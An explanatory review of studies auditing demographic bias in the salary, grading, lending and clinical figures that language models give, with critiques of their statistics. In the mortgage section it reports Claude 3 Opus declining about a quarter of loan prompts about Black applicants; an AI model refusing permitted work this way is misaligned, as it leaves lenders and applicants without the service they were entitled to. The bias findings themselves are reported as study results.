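News stories about the study often quoted a contrast between $280,000 for a woman and $400,000 for a man, which appears to be a single pair of answers, not an average. Overall, 111 of 400 comparisons between groups (27.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The share ranged from 21% for GPT-4o mini to 34% for Mixtral 8x22B. Women often received lower figures than men, and refugees mostly received lower figures than expatriates.

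The share of comparisons that are statistically significant doesn't measure how large the dollar differences are. With 30 replies, a $1,000 difference can be significant if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, while a larger difference could go undetected if the model's answers are scattered. The descriptors also imply different things about a person's career. An "expatriate" is often a professional whose employer has sent them abroad, so a model might associate the word with experience.

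The researchers then combined the descriptions that had received the highest average salaries into one persona and those that had received the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher salary recommendations than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. This is good evidence that the effects of several descriptors can add up. But the researchers chose these descriptions after seeing the first results, so the test doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would receive different advice.

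### Better ratings and lower pay

A model may favour a group in one decision but not in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, and its models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, date from then or earlier.

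On average across the models, women were about 14% more likely than men to be hired with the same résumé, and they mostly received higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average. The largest gap was in consulting, where one version of the prompt led Mistral 7B to offer women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

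The hiring result is weaker than the average suggests. With the plainest prompt, hiring decisions differed significantly by gender in only five of 13 combinations of model and name set. The average also includes prompts with instructions to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, and some of the clearest differences came from those prompts.

Gerszberg and colleagues call higher ratings combined with lower pay a double standard. They suggest that models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias. A question about hiring looks more like such a test than a question about pay does. This would explain the pattern, but the study doesn't test it. A company that checked only whether its model shortlisted women fairly could miss that the model offered them less money.

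### Gender gaps in more recent models

The most detailed evidence on newer models comes from *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026). In two experiments, the researchers sent 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer.

The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests, modelled on how professionals had used an AI negotiation coach. The prompts described the user as a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, who worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant, and gave little other information. On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men, with a 95% confidence interval from $2,097 to $2,720. Men received higher recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation.

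For the second experiment, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They signalled gender through first names and pronouns and sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four recommended significantly more for men. The gap averaged $5,820. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594.

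The average therefore depends heavily on Claude. Every model received the same number of requests, so the other three must have had an average gap of only about $2,500. Born and colleagues advise against relying on the pooled figure and give more weight to the finding that all four gaps are in the same direction.

The first experiment used prompts for open-ended advice, while the second used prompts for a target salary, a range and a ranking of job benefits. The difference between $2,408 and $5,820 therefore does not show that names have a stronger effect than an explicit statement of gender.

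The standardised gaps in the second experiment ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen answer for a man would exceed one for a woman about 54% of the time at the smallest gap and 65% at the largest. No user could spot this from their own conversation. Even someone who tried the prompt once with each gender would often get a higher number for the woman.

The models also recommended wider salary ranges for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges averaged $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women, while GPT-5.4 mini's averaged $57,618 and $55,093. Across the four models, the difference ranged from $919 to $6,892 and averaged $2,961. Born and colleagues interpret the wider ranges as encouraging men to consider more possible outcomes. Some of the difference could arise simply because a range of plus or minus 15% gets wider in dollars as the salary rises. Comparing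 the widths as percentages of the target would help separate the two explanations.

The advice about other parts of the job offer also differed. In the first experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second, the models ranked 25 possible benefits, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Some of these benefits are worth a lot of money, so a man who negotiates for stock and a woman who negotiates for flexible hours could end up with very different pay even if they started with the same target salary.

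To check whether the rankings followed traditional roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each benefit with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a benefit with caregiving, the more the models tended to prioritise it for women (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71).

One defence of the models is that women may care more about flexibility on average, so the models are predicting what the user wants. Born and colleagues reply that the users had said nothing about their families or preferences, and that applying a group average to them is discrimination even if the average is accurate. The defence is also harder to apply to the target salary. A woman may eventually accept less money in exchange for flexible hours, but that is no reason to start by asking for less.

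Both experiments compare women with men, not with a user of unstated gender, so they can't show whether the models lower the figure for women, raise it for men or do some of each. The names in the second experiment were all stereotypically White, and all the prompts were in English and about American jobs. The experiments measured only the advice. How much pay a user would lose depends on whether they follow it and how the employer responds.

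### Pay advice for 87 groups in India

RupeeBias, the Indian audit by Nair and colleagues, has 39,150 prompts covering 87 groups defined by caste, religion, region, gender, disability, or urban or rural origin. In each prompt, a user asks what starting salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge for freelance work. Every user is a software worker or a computer science graduate, and every prompt exists in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

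Across nine models, two otherwise identical prompts about different groups produced numbers that differed by 20.2% on average. The average ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India. On a salary of one million rupees, a 20% gap is 200,000 rupees a year.

The table shows the results for the English prompts. A higher Kendall's W means the models ranked the groups more consistently. The last column shows the lowest correlation between the group rankings from any two wordings of the question.

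| Model | Mean relative gap | Pairs differing by more than 10% | Kendall's W | Agreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% | 27% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 32% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.3% | 19% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| GLM 5.1 | 16.5% | 43% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 52% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 49% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
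| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.0% | 64% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 78% | 0.12 | −0.08 |

The models with the largest gaps were generally the least consistent in which groups got higher figures. DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B ranked the groups in almost unrelated orders when the wording of the question changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps but ranked the groups more consistently, especially in Hinglish (W = 0.34). A user from a group that Opus tends to rank low might therefore be worse off with it, because asking again about a different job is less likely to produce a high figure.

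The favoured groups also differed between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures to Jain users than to Muslim, Christian or Sikh users, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar figures to users of the main religions. Kimi K2.5 gave men lower figures than the other genders. The 20.2% average combines gaps that favour different groups, so it does not mean that models offer disadvantaged groups in India 20% less.

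The average also gives more weight to some kinds of identity than others. The 30 regional identities form 435 pairs and the 24 castes form 276, while the five genders form only ten. About 83% of the comparisons for a given prompt are between two regions or two castes, so a model could treat men and women very differently with hardly any effect on its overall score.

### How much of the gap is noise

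RupeeBias doesn't directly measure how much of the 20.2% gap is due to the groups. Nair and colleagues used one reply per prompt at temperature 0, and report no reruns of the same prompt or placebo changes to it. But several patterns in the results suggest that much of the gap is noise or a general sensitivity to wording.

The gaps are similar whatever the descriptor is about. Changing the regional identity in the English prompt moved GPT-5.4's number by 18.5% on average, compared with 17.1% for gender, 19.4% for caste and 20.6% for disability. A more likely explanation than stereotyping is that almost any change to the sentence moves the model's answers. It is hard to believe that the model has stereotypes strong enough to produce gaps like this between hundreds of pairs of regions.

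Apart from a correction for ties, Kendall's W equals the share of the variation in the rankings that comes from stable differences between the groups. In English, this share is about 27% for the most consistent models and 11% for DeepSeek V3.2. Random rankings would give between 1% and 6%, depending on the task. So the groups have a real effect, but most of the variation in their order is inconsistent from prompt to prompt.

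Some of that remaining variation could still be bias. For example, a model might favour one caste for jobs at Google and another for jobs at an outsourcing company. Rerunning the prompts would show whether such a pattern recurs, and testing a placebo would show whether a non-demographic descriptor can also produce it.

Even a fairly small consistent share can matter. If the amounts varied in the same proportions as the ranks, the stable differences alone would give Claude Opus 4.7 a mean gap of about $12.5\% \times \sqrt{0.27} \approx 6.5\%$. The square root is needed because W is a share of the variance, while the gap grows with the standard deviation. The estimate is rough because ranks don't show how far apart the amounts are, but it suggests that the 12.5% gap is partly bias and partly noise.

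Round numbers probably inflate the gaps too. People tend to give raises in whole percentages, and so do models. If a model is almost equally likely to recommend a raise of 10% or 12%, a trivial change to the prompt can switch its answer from one to the other, which is a relative gap of 18%. Many of the models had their largest gaps on the raise task.

A few very large gaps can also raise the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest share of pairs that differed by more than 10%, yet its mean gap was larger than that of three other models. Its pairs above the threshold must therefore differ by at least 32% on average, and probably by much more. One possible cause is an error in converting units. Many prompts give salaries in lakhs (a lakh is 100,000 rupees) and ask for the answer in single rupees. If a model writes 12,000,000 instead of 1,200,000 in one reply, the relative gap is 164%. Such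 an error would be a serious problem for the user but may be unrelated to their caste.

The gender gaps that Born and colleagues found are much less likely to be noise, because the researchers averaged signed gaps over thousands of replies and the gaps pointed the same way in every model. The choice of names is a more serious source of uncertainty in their second experiment.

### Whether a village is a reason for lower pay

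Urban or rural origin had the most consistent effect in RupeeBias. In English, it produced the largest mean gap in seven of the nine models and the highest Kendall's W in eight. It is also the easiest identity to justify as a factor, since wages and living costs are lower in Indian villages than in the big cities.

However, "I am from a village" describes where the user comes from, not where the job is. A software engineer who grew up in a village and works for Google in Bengaluru does the same work as a colleague who grew up in the city. The model is biased if it lowers the salary because of the engineer's origin. If it interprets the sentence to mean that the user lives and will work in a village, a lower figure could be a reasonable estimate of local pay.

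That second reading is more plausible for starting salaries than for raises. The prompts about raises name the employer and give the user's current salary and latest performance rating, so the mention of a village gives little reason to change the percentage. The prompts about starting salaries mention neither an employer nor a city, so the model has to infer where the job is.

Freelance prices are the most debatable case. In one set of prompts that varied the client's identity instead of the developer's, models often recommended charging a client from a major city more than a client from a village for the same website. Businesses sometimes charge according to what a customer can pay, but the work is the same for both clients, and a client from a village may run a company in Mumbai.

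Nair and colleagues treat "What salary should I expect?" and a question about what salary to aim for as two versions of the same question. The first is closer to a descriptive question and the second to a normative one. This difference makes the results harder to interpret and could explain some of the disagreement between wordings.

An audit could distinguish between the two readings by stating the job's location in every prompt and varying only the user's origin. Any consistent gap between origins would then be hard to justify. A second set of prompts could vary the job's location, and the audit could compare the resulting gaps with actual pay differences between those places.

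The results for disability don't have this ambiguity. Several models consistently recommended lower amounts to users who said they had an intellectual disability than to users who said they had no disability. In the prompts about raises, both users had the same job, salary and performance rating, so the model already had the employer's judgement of their work.

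## Grades, loan terms and clinical numbers for identical cases

Teachers, lenders and doctors who ask a model for a number usually give it the whole case, including the student's answer, the applicant's finances or the patient's symptoms. The model has less to infer than when someone asks what salary to request, so a gap between demographic groups is harder to justify.

### Marking the same work for different students

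In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) had four models grade identical work under different student identities. Each prompt contained a rubric, a question, an answer and a line about the student, such as "Camila, Ethnicity: Hispanic". The models scored maths and coding answers 1 if correct and 0 if not, and essays from 1 to 6. The models, all old now, ran at temperature 0.

The main measure is the share of answers or essays that received different grades under at least two identities. To get a noise baseline, the researchers replaced the identity with neutral placeholders, such as "XXXXX" or "[NAME]", and counted how often the grade changed.

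| Work | What changed | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Race | 17% | 0% | 6% | 1% |
| Maths | Gender | 13% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Maths | Placeholder | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | Race | 14% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| Coding | Gender | 8% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| Coding | Placeholder | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Essays | Race | 16.7% | 6.7% | 10% | 13.3% |
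| Essays | Gender | 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Essays | Placeholder | 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |

Zhou and Di Eugenio conclude that identities consistently change grades more often than placeholders do. Most of the table supports this, but Gemini's essay scores changed more often with a placeholder than with race.

The race figures are also more inflated by noise, because they compare four groups, and four versions of a prompt have more chances to disagree than two. If the baseline compares two placeholders, and they get different grades on 9% of maths answers, noise alone would make four versions disagree on about 16% to 18%. GPT-4o's 17% for race in maths is within that range. The same calculation raises Gemini's 6% baseline for coding to about 12%, which is still below its 18% for race.

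The evidence is better for essays, which have no single correct score. Claude and Llama almost never changed a maths grade, but race changed 6.7% of Claude's essay scores and 13.3% of Llama's. The direction was also similar across models. In the largest racial gap, Asian students scored below Hispanic students in three models and below White students in Gemini.

The essay sample was small, though. All the essay percentages are multiples of 3.3, which suggests 30 essays, so even the largest difference between two groups (13.3%) comes from four essays. Zhou and Di Eugenio report this difference as significant at the 5% level, but significance at that level requires at least six disagreements in the exact version of McNemar's test. The agreement between models is more persuasive than any one model's result, although they all marked the same essays.

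Asking for a rationale barely reduced the differences. In one example, a student correctly solved 19 − 3 = 2 + r to get r = 14. The model gave full marks when the student was called Emily but zero when she was called Ebony. In its explanation for the zero, the model worked out that r = 14 and then marked that answer wrong. A teacher would catch the mistake by reading the explanation, but not by seeing only the grade.

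*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, put demographic cues in the student's work itself. One set of six maths answers mentions a Tesla, violin recitals and family shopping at Whole Foods. The other mentions a pickup truck, quinceañeras and shopping at Dollar General, so it signals ethnicity as well as social class. Four of the six answers in each set are right, which should earn 67%. Eight models graded each set 30 times.

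Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the Dollar General set 10.2 points less on average, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 2.1 points less. GPT-4o mini gave it 1 point more, but the difference was not significant. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had no gap because they did not deduct points for the two wrong answers and gave both sets full marks every time.

The 30 runs show that Gemini's gap is not sampling noise, but they all use the same pair of answer sheets. No control version replaced Whole Foods with another expensive shop. The two answers may also have differed slightly. In the published example, the student's change comes to $23.03 at Whole Foods and "$23.0" at Dollar General. If the models received that text, a stricter grader could reasonably mark the second answer down.

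### What a model expects from a name

A model can also predict a student's performance without seeing any work. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 45,000 combinations of first and last names and asked it to predict maths scores, hourly pay as a research assistant and the chance of becoming a chief executive.

| Names | School maths score, boys | Difference for girls | Hourly pay, men | Difference for women |
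|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | +0.9 | $20.40 | −$0.30 |
| Indian | 85.6 | +1.4 | $20.10 | −$0.50 |
| White | 84.7 | +2.0 | $20.10 | −$0.20 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | +1.9 | $18.50 | −$0.30 |
| Thai | 79.2 | +0.6 | $17.90 | −$0.10 |

The model predicted better marks but slightly lower pay for girls. Gerszberg and colleagues found a similar pattern for women, who received higher ratings but lower offers. The highest and lowest scores in the table both belonged to Asian groups, so an audit that treated "Asian" as one group would have averaged them together.

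These are guesses about strangers, and some may reflect real group averages, so they don't show that the model would grade the same work differently. It's also unclear how stable they are. In one set of results for a national maths competition, the guesses are 21 points higher for boys with White names than for boys with Thai names (133.9 against 113.2). In another set from the same paper, which compares Western and ethnic first names, the gap between these two groups is one point (122.8 against 121.8). A change in the prompts or the sample of names could explain this, but either way the setup affected the guesses more than the groups did.

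### Mortgages by stated race and credit score

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed lending experiment, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked GPT-4 Turbo to approve or deny each loan and choose an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

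Black applicants' approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower on average, and their interest rate was 35 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). As the model could only move in half-point steps, this is equivalent to choosing the next rate up for Black applicants in seven out of ten pairs. The gaps were larger at lower credit scores. The regression in the study implies:

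| Credit score | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.4 points | 49 basis points |
| 715 | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| 790 | 2.6 points | 21 basis points |

The approval gap at a credit score of 790 was bound to be small, because the model approved nearly everyone with that score. Race still affected well-qualified applicants, who got a higher interest rate if they were Black. For a borrower with a score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, Bowen and colleagues estimate that the rate gap would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

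The average gaps are unlikely to be noise, because they come from 3,000 pairs and the approval gap has a standard error of 0.5 points. The researchers also tested applications that didn't mention race. White and Asian applicants did slightly better than applicants of unstated race, while Hispanic applicants did worse and Black applicants did worst. This suggests that mentioning race doesn't in itself make the model more cautious, since the White label should then have lowered approvals too.

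In the same experiment on eight models available in April 2024, all eight gave Black applicants higher interest rates. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black one, even after repeated attempts. Among the applications it answered, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. The refusals may have been an attempt to avoid discrimination, but a lender using the model would have had to process a larger share of Black applicants some other way.

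Among real mortgage lenders, the risk factors on record explain all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the racial gap in denials, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe explain at least part of the rest. Differences in risk can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap, because the applications were identical.

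Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in slides on the same project, compared the model with lenders using 1,000 real loans for which they knew the borrower's race, credit score and payment record. Black borrowers were about as likely as others to fall behind on payments, and after adjustment for credit risk, lenders had charged them similar rates. The model also recommended similar rates for comparable borrowers when the prompt left out race, but it recommended about 43 basis points more for Black borrowers when the prompt included it. The sample contains only approved loans, so it can't show how well rejected applicants would have kept up with payments.

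### More financial detail does not always help

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) covers 197 simulated applicants and five open models from 2024. The prompt contained either the applicant's race and credit score alone, or those plus income, loan size, debts and property value. A positive gap means a higher rate for the Black applicant.

| Model | Gap with score only | Pairs with different rates | Gap with full application | Pairs with different rates |
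|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 36% | 5 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 16% | 32 | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 51% | 14 | 23% |
| Command R | −97 | 89% | 23 | 35% |
| Command R+ | 10 | 54% | 16 | 42% |

With only a credit score, Command R gave Black applicants interest rates that were almost a full percentage point lower. With a full application, all five models gave them higher rates, but the gaps were mostly moderate. Four of the models had already given Black applicants higher rates when they had only a credit score. The extra detail reduced the gap for two of them and increased it for the other two, so the reference-number effect that Salinas and colleagues found for prices doesn't apply consistently to loans.

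Llama 3.1 70B gave both applicants the same rate in 83% of pairs, so the average gap of 32 basis points comes entirely from the other 17%, where the rates must differ by almost two percentage points on average. A handful of extreme answers may account for this. Cook and Kazinnik did not include a placebo edit to test whether changing an irrelevant detail would produce similar jumps.

Researchers also had the model play a White or Black loan officer. With just a credit score in the prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants when playing a White officer and 37 basis points less when playing a Black officer. With a full application, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as the White officer and 7 as the Black officer. A persona prompt can therefore reverse the gap when the prompt contains little other information about the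 applicant.

### Names and neighbourhoods

A lender would rarely give a model the applicant's race, but names and addresses are harder to remove. When Bowen and colleagues used names instead of stated race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 10 basis points. Naming a city with a large Black population raised the interest rate by 6 basis points but had no significant effect on approvals.

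Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no racial gap in the mortgage decisions of newer open models. They compared 1,500 pairs of synthetic applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a White person. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, approved both groups equally often.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the small effect of names on GPT-4 Turbo. If the decisions were about as variable in both studies, 1,500 pairs would give a good chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points, but not one of 1.3. However, Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the model's scores for "approve" and "deny", which can shift without changing the decision. These scores didn't differ by race either, which makes the null result considerably stronger.

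The gap was much larger when the cue was a statistic about the neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 8,373 real applications that a lender had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They presented each application once as it was and once with the figures for a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the only other change was the area's relative income, which they matched closely.

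Averaged over states and groups, Llama 3.1 8B's denial rate was 12 percentage points higher for applications in their original areas than for the same applications in White areas. The gap was 8.8 points for a finance-adapted version of Llama, 4.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications were placed in White areas.

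Even Mistral gave different reasons for denying the two versions. When it denied both versions of an application, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" 51.3% of the time for the version from a Hispanic area in New York and 7.7% of the time for the White version. The finance model cited credit history more often for several minority areas, although the prompts didn't include any. Applicants can't fix a credit problem that the model made up, or challenge a reason as vague as "Other".

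The missing credit history is also a weakness of the experiment. With so little information about the applicant, the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they would in a real application. The prompts used a chat format that the models weren't trained on, and the experiment had no placebo, such as a change to an irrelevant statistic about the area. All four models are small, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones.

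### Medical questions with one extra sentence

*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested nine models on 2,364 questions from American medical licensing exams. The researchers added a sentence to the questions saying that the patient was heterosexual or homosexual, or Catholic, Muslim or atheist. These details were not supposed to affect the answer. The "heterosexual" version is a useful baseline for the "homosexual" one because both add a sentence about sexual orientation.

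| Model | Original accuracy | Change, "heterosexual" | Change, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.4% | −0.3 | −1.0 |

Across all nine models, the "homosexual" sentence lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points and the "heterosexual" sentence by 1.2, so nearly half the drop occurred even when the sentence described the majority group. The difference between the two sentences was statistically significant in only two models, GPT-4.1 mini and OpenBioLLM. For GPT-5.1, the difference was about 13 questions out of 2,364.

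The effect on GPT-5.1 was larger when it had to write an answer without seeing the options. In that format, the "homosexual" sentence lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points and the "heterosexual" sentence by 0.6, a significant difference. In one case, the model correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease, but switched to an HIV-related cause when the patient was described as homosexual. HIV is more common among gay men, so a doctor might consider it, but nothing else in the case supported the diagnosis. Exam questions tend to include personal details for a reason, so a model may have learned to treat this one as a clue.

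Testoni and Calixto also measured confidence, which matters because a hospital might send only the uncertain cases to a doctor. They didn't ask the models how sure they were. They sampled ten answers to each question, shuffled the options each time, and calculated how much the answers agreed. If $p_k$ is the share of answers choosing option $k$, the confidence is

$$c = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln 4}$$

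Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an eight-to-two split between two options gives 0.64. The researchers then checked whether confidence matched accuracy using the Brier score, which is the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

When the prompt included the "homosexual" sentence, GPT-5.1's confidence fell by 1.3 points, about as much as its accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points but its confidence fell by only 0.1, so a rule that sent uncertain cases to a doctor would miss most of the added errors. Brier scores worsened by up to 32%, but from a low starting point. GPT-5.1's score rose 6% from 0.07, an increase of about 0.004.

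### Triage and pain

Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, is more open to judgment than a task with a fixed answer but less so than an open estimate. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* uses 60 cases and four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Published guidelines helped physicians set the correct level for each case. When a model's recommendations differ between groups, comparing them with the correct levels can show which group it sends home too readily.

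Hospital records are a less reliable standard. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* tests changes of sex and race on five-level scales. It notes that one of its three datasets relies on nurses' first assessments, which can be wrong. If nurses had underestimated the urgency of one group's symptoms, a model that did the same would look accurate. Comparing a model's answers to a counterfactual pair avoids this problem, although it can't show which answer is better.

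Pain ratings have no external standard, but the equivalence Young and Matthews found between groups is reassuring. How the model learns about a user's group may matter too. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) gave models an earlier conversation with the user instead of a stated identity. Answers to yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether to see a doctor about poor sleep, were among those that differed least between groups. The study didn't use patient records, so it provides little evidence about how a hospital's model would treat a patient whose file states their group.

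### Kidney function and the number 1.159

Doctors have disagreed about whether a patient's race should change estimates of kidney function. Laboratories measure the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, and use an equation to estimate the filtration rate from it. A rate that stays below 60 for at least three months indicates chronic kidney disease.

For a man with a creatinine level $S$ above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the widely used 2009 equation was

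$$\text{rate}_{2009} = 141\left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}]$$

A 58-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL gets an estimated kidney function (eGFR) of 55 if he isn't Black and about 64 if he is. The higher estimate is above the threshold of 60, which could delay a Black patient's diagnosis or referral to a specialist.

The factor came from data in which Black participants had better kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine level. Its defenders could therefore argue that leaving it out would make the estimates less accurate. Critics replied that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body, and that the adjustment could keep Black patients from getting care they needed. The 2021 equation dropped race and refitted the other terms:

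$$\text{rate}_{2021} = 142\left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

It gives both men about 58.

There seems to be no published test of whether the leading models of 2026 still apply the old race factor. Testing this would be simple because the equations give different answers. A model that gave this patient 64 when the prompt described him as Black and 55 otherwise would be using the 2009 equation. If it gave 55 in both cases, there would be no gap, but the model would be using the 2009 equation without its race term, and both answers would be too low by the current standard. An auditor should therefore check the numbers as well as the gap, and should ask explicitly for the current estimate, since a researcher reconstructing a patient's 2015 record may have good reason to want the 64.

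## Why audits reach different verdicts

Audits of similar models can disagree even about which group the models favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, mostly of hiring decisions. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B in two ways. The models chose female names more often when selecting from a set of job candidates, but assigned lower salaries to female names when given one candidate at a time. The tests differed in both the question and the number of candidates in the prompt, so it's unclear which difference caused the reversal.

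### Four signals for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest comparison of cues, with 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about salaries, symptoms or legal problems. The salary prompts asked for a dollar figure, and the others asked for a yes or no. The researchers signalled that a user was Black or White through a descriptor, a first name, an earlier conversation or, for Black users only, African American English. The names came from three lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race and gender. GPT-5 nano translated the prompts into African American English, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated parts and corrected two. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

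For each base prompt $i$ and cue $c$, the researchers measured how far the cue moved the average answer from the answer without any cue:

$$d_{i,c} = \bar y_{i,c} - \bar y_{i,0}$$

They then calculated the correlation across prompts between the shifts produced by two cues for the same group. If the cues were interchangeable, dialect would raise the answer on the same prompts as a Black name, and the correlation would be close to 1.

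| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and descriptors | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The answers given to Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the prompts used the same kind of cue, while the answers given to the same group had a correlation of 0.66 when the kind of cue differed. The pattern of answers therefore depended more on how the prompt signalled the group than on which group it signalled.

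The highest correlations are less informative than they look, because every shift is measured from the same no-cue answer. That answer is based on one reply per prompt for GPT-5.2 and three for the other models, at temperature 1. If a no-cue salary is $5,000 too low by chance, every cue will seem to raise it by $5,000. Even if no cue had any effect, two lists of names would have a correlation close to 1, because averaging over the names removes nearly all the noise except this shared error. The 0.99 for names therefore doesn't show that names have a consistent effect, or any effect. Dialect has as few replies per prompt as the baseline, so shared error alone would give it a correlation with names of about $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The actual figures for dialect and earlier conversations are lower than shared error alone would produce, so those cues do have different effects.

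The next step was to compare the groups. For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users. They did this for all nine combinations of model and kind of advice. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count was also eight out of nine for gender. All the salary combinations contained such a reversal, but the ratios were mostly close to 1:

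| Salary advice | Black/White, lowest | Black/White, highest | Female/male, lowest | Female/male, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.018 | 0.999 | 1.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 1.015 | 0.976 | 1.007 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.920 | 1.006 | 0.976 | 1.004 |

On a salary of $90,000, GPT-5.2's results range from $90 less for Black users to $1,620 more. The $90 gap is trivial, but with so many prompts even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. OLMo 2's lowest ratio represents a much larger gap of 8%, or $7,200. That ratio comes from the dialect test, which compares prompts in African American English with the original standard English prompts, which signal no race. The tests of other cues compare Black users with users whom the prompt marks as White.

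An audit using only one cue would have reached a different verdict from the majority of cues in 23 of 71 cases for race (32.4%) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6%). Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations, while names rarely did. Each list of names has its own vote, so names make up three of the seven or eight votes in each combination. The majority may be wrong, so these figures are not error rates for audits. A cue also counts as disagreeing if it shows no gap where the majority shows one, which is a milder conflict than a reversal.

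### What the model infers, and what else the cue contains

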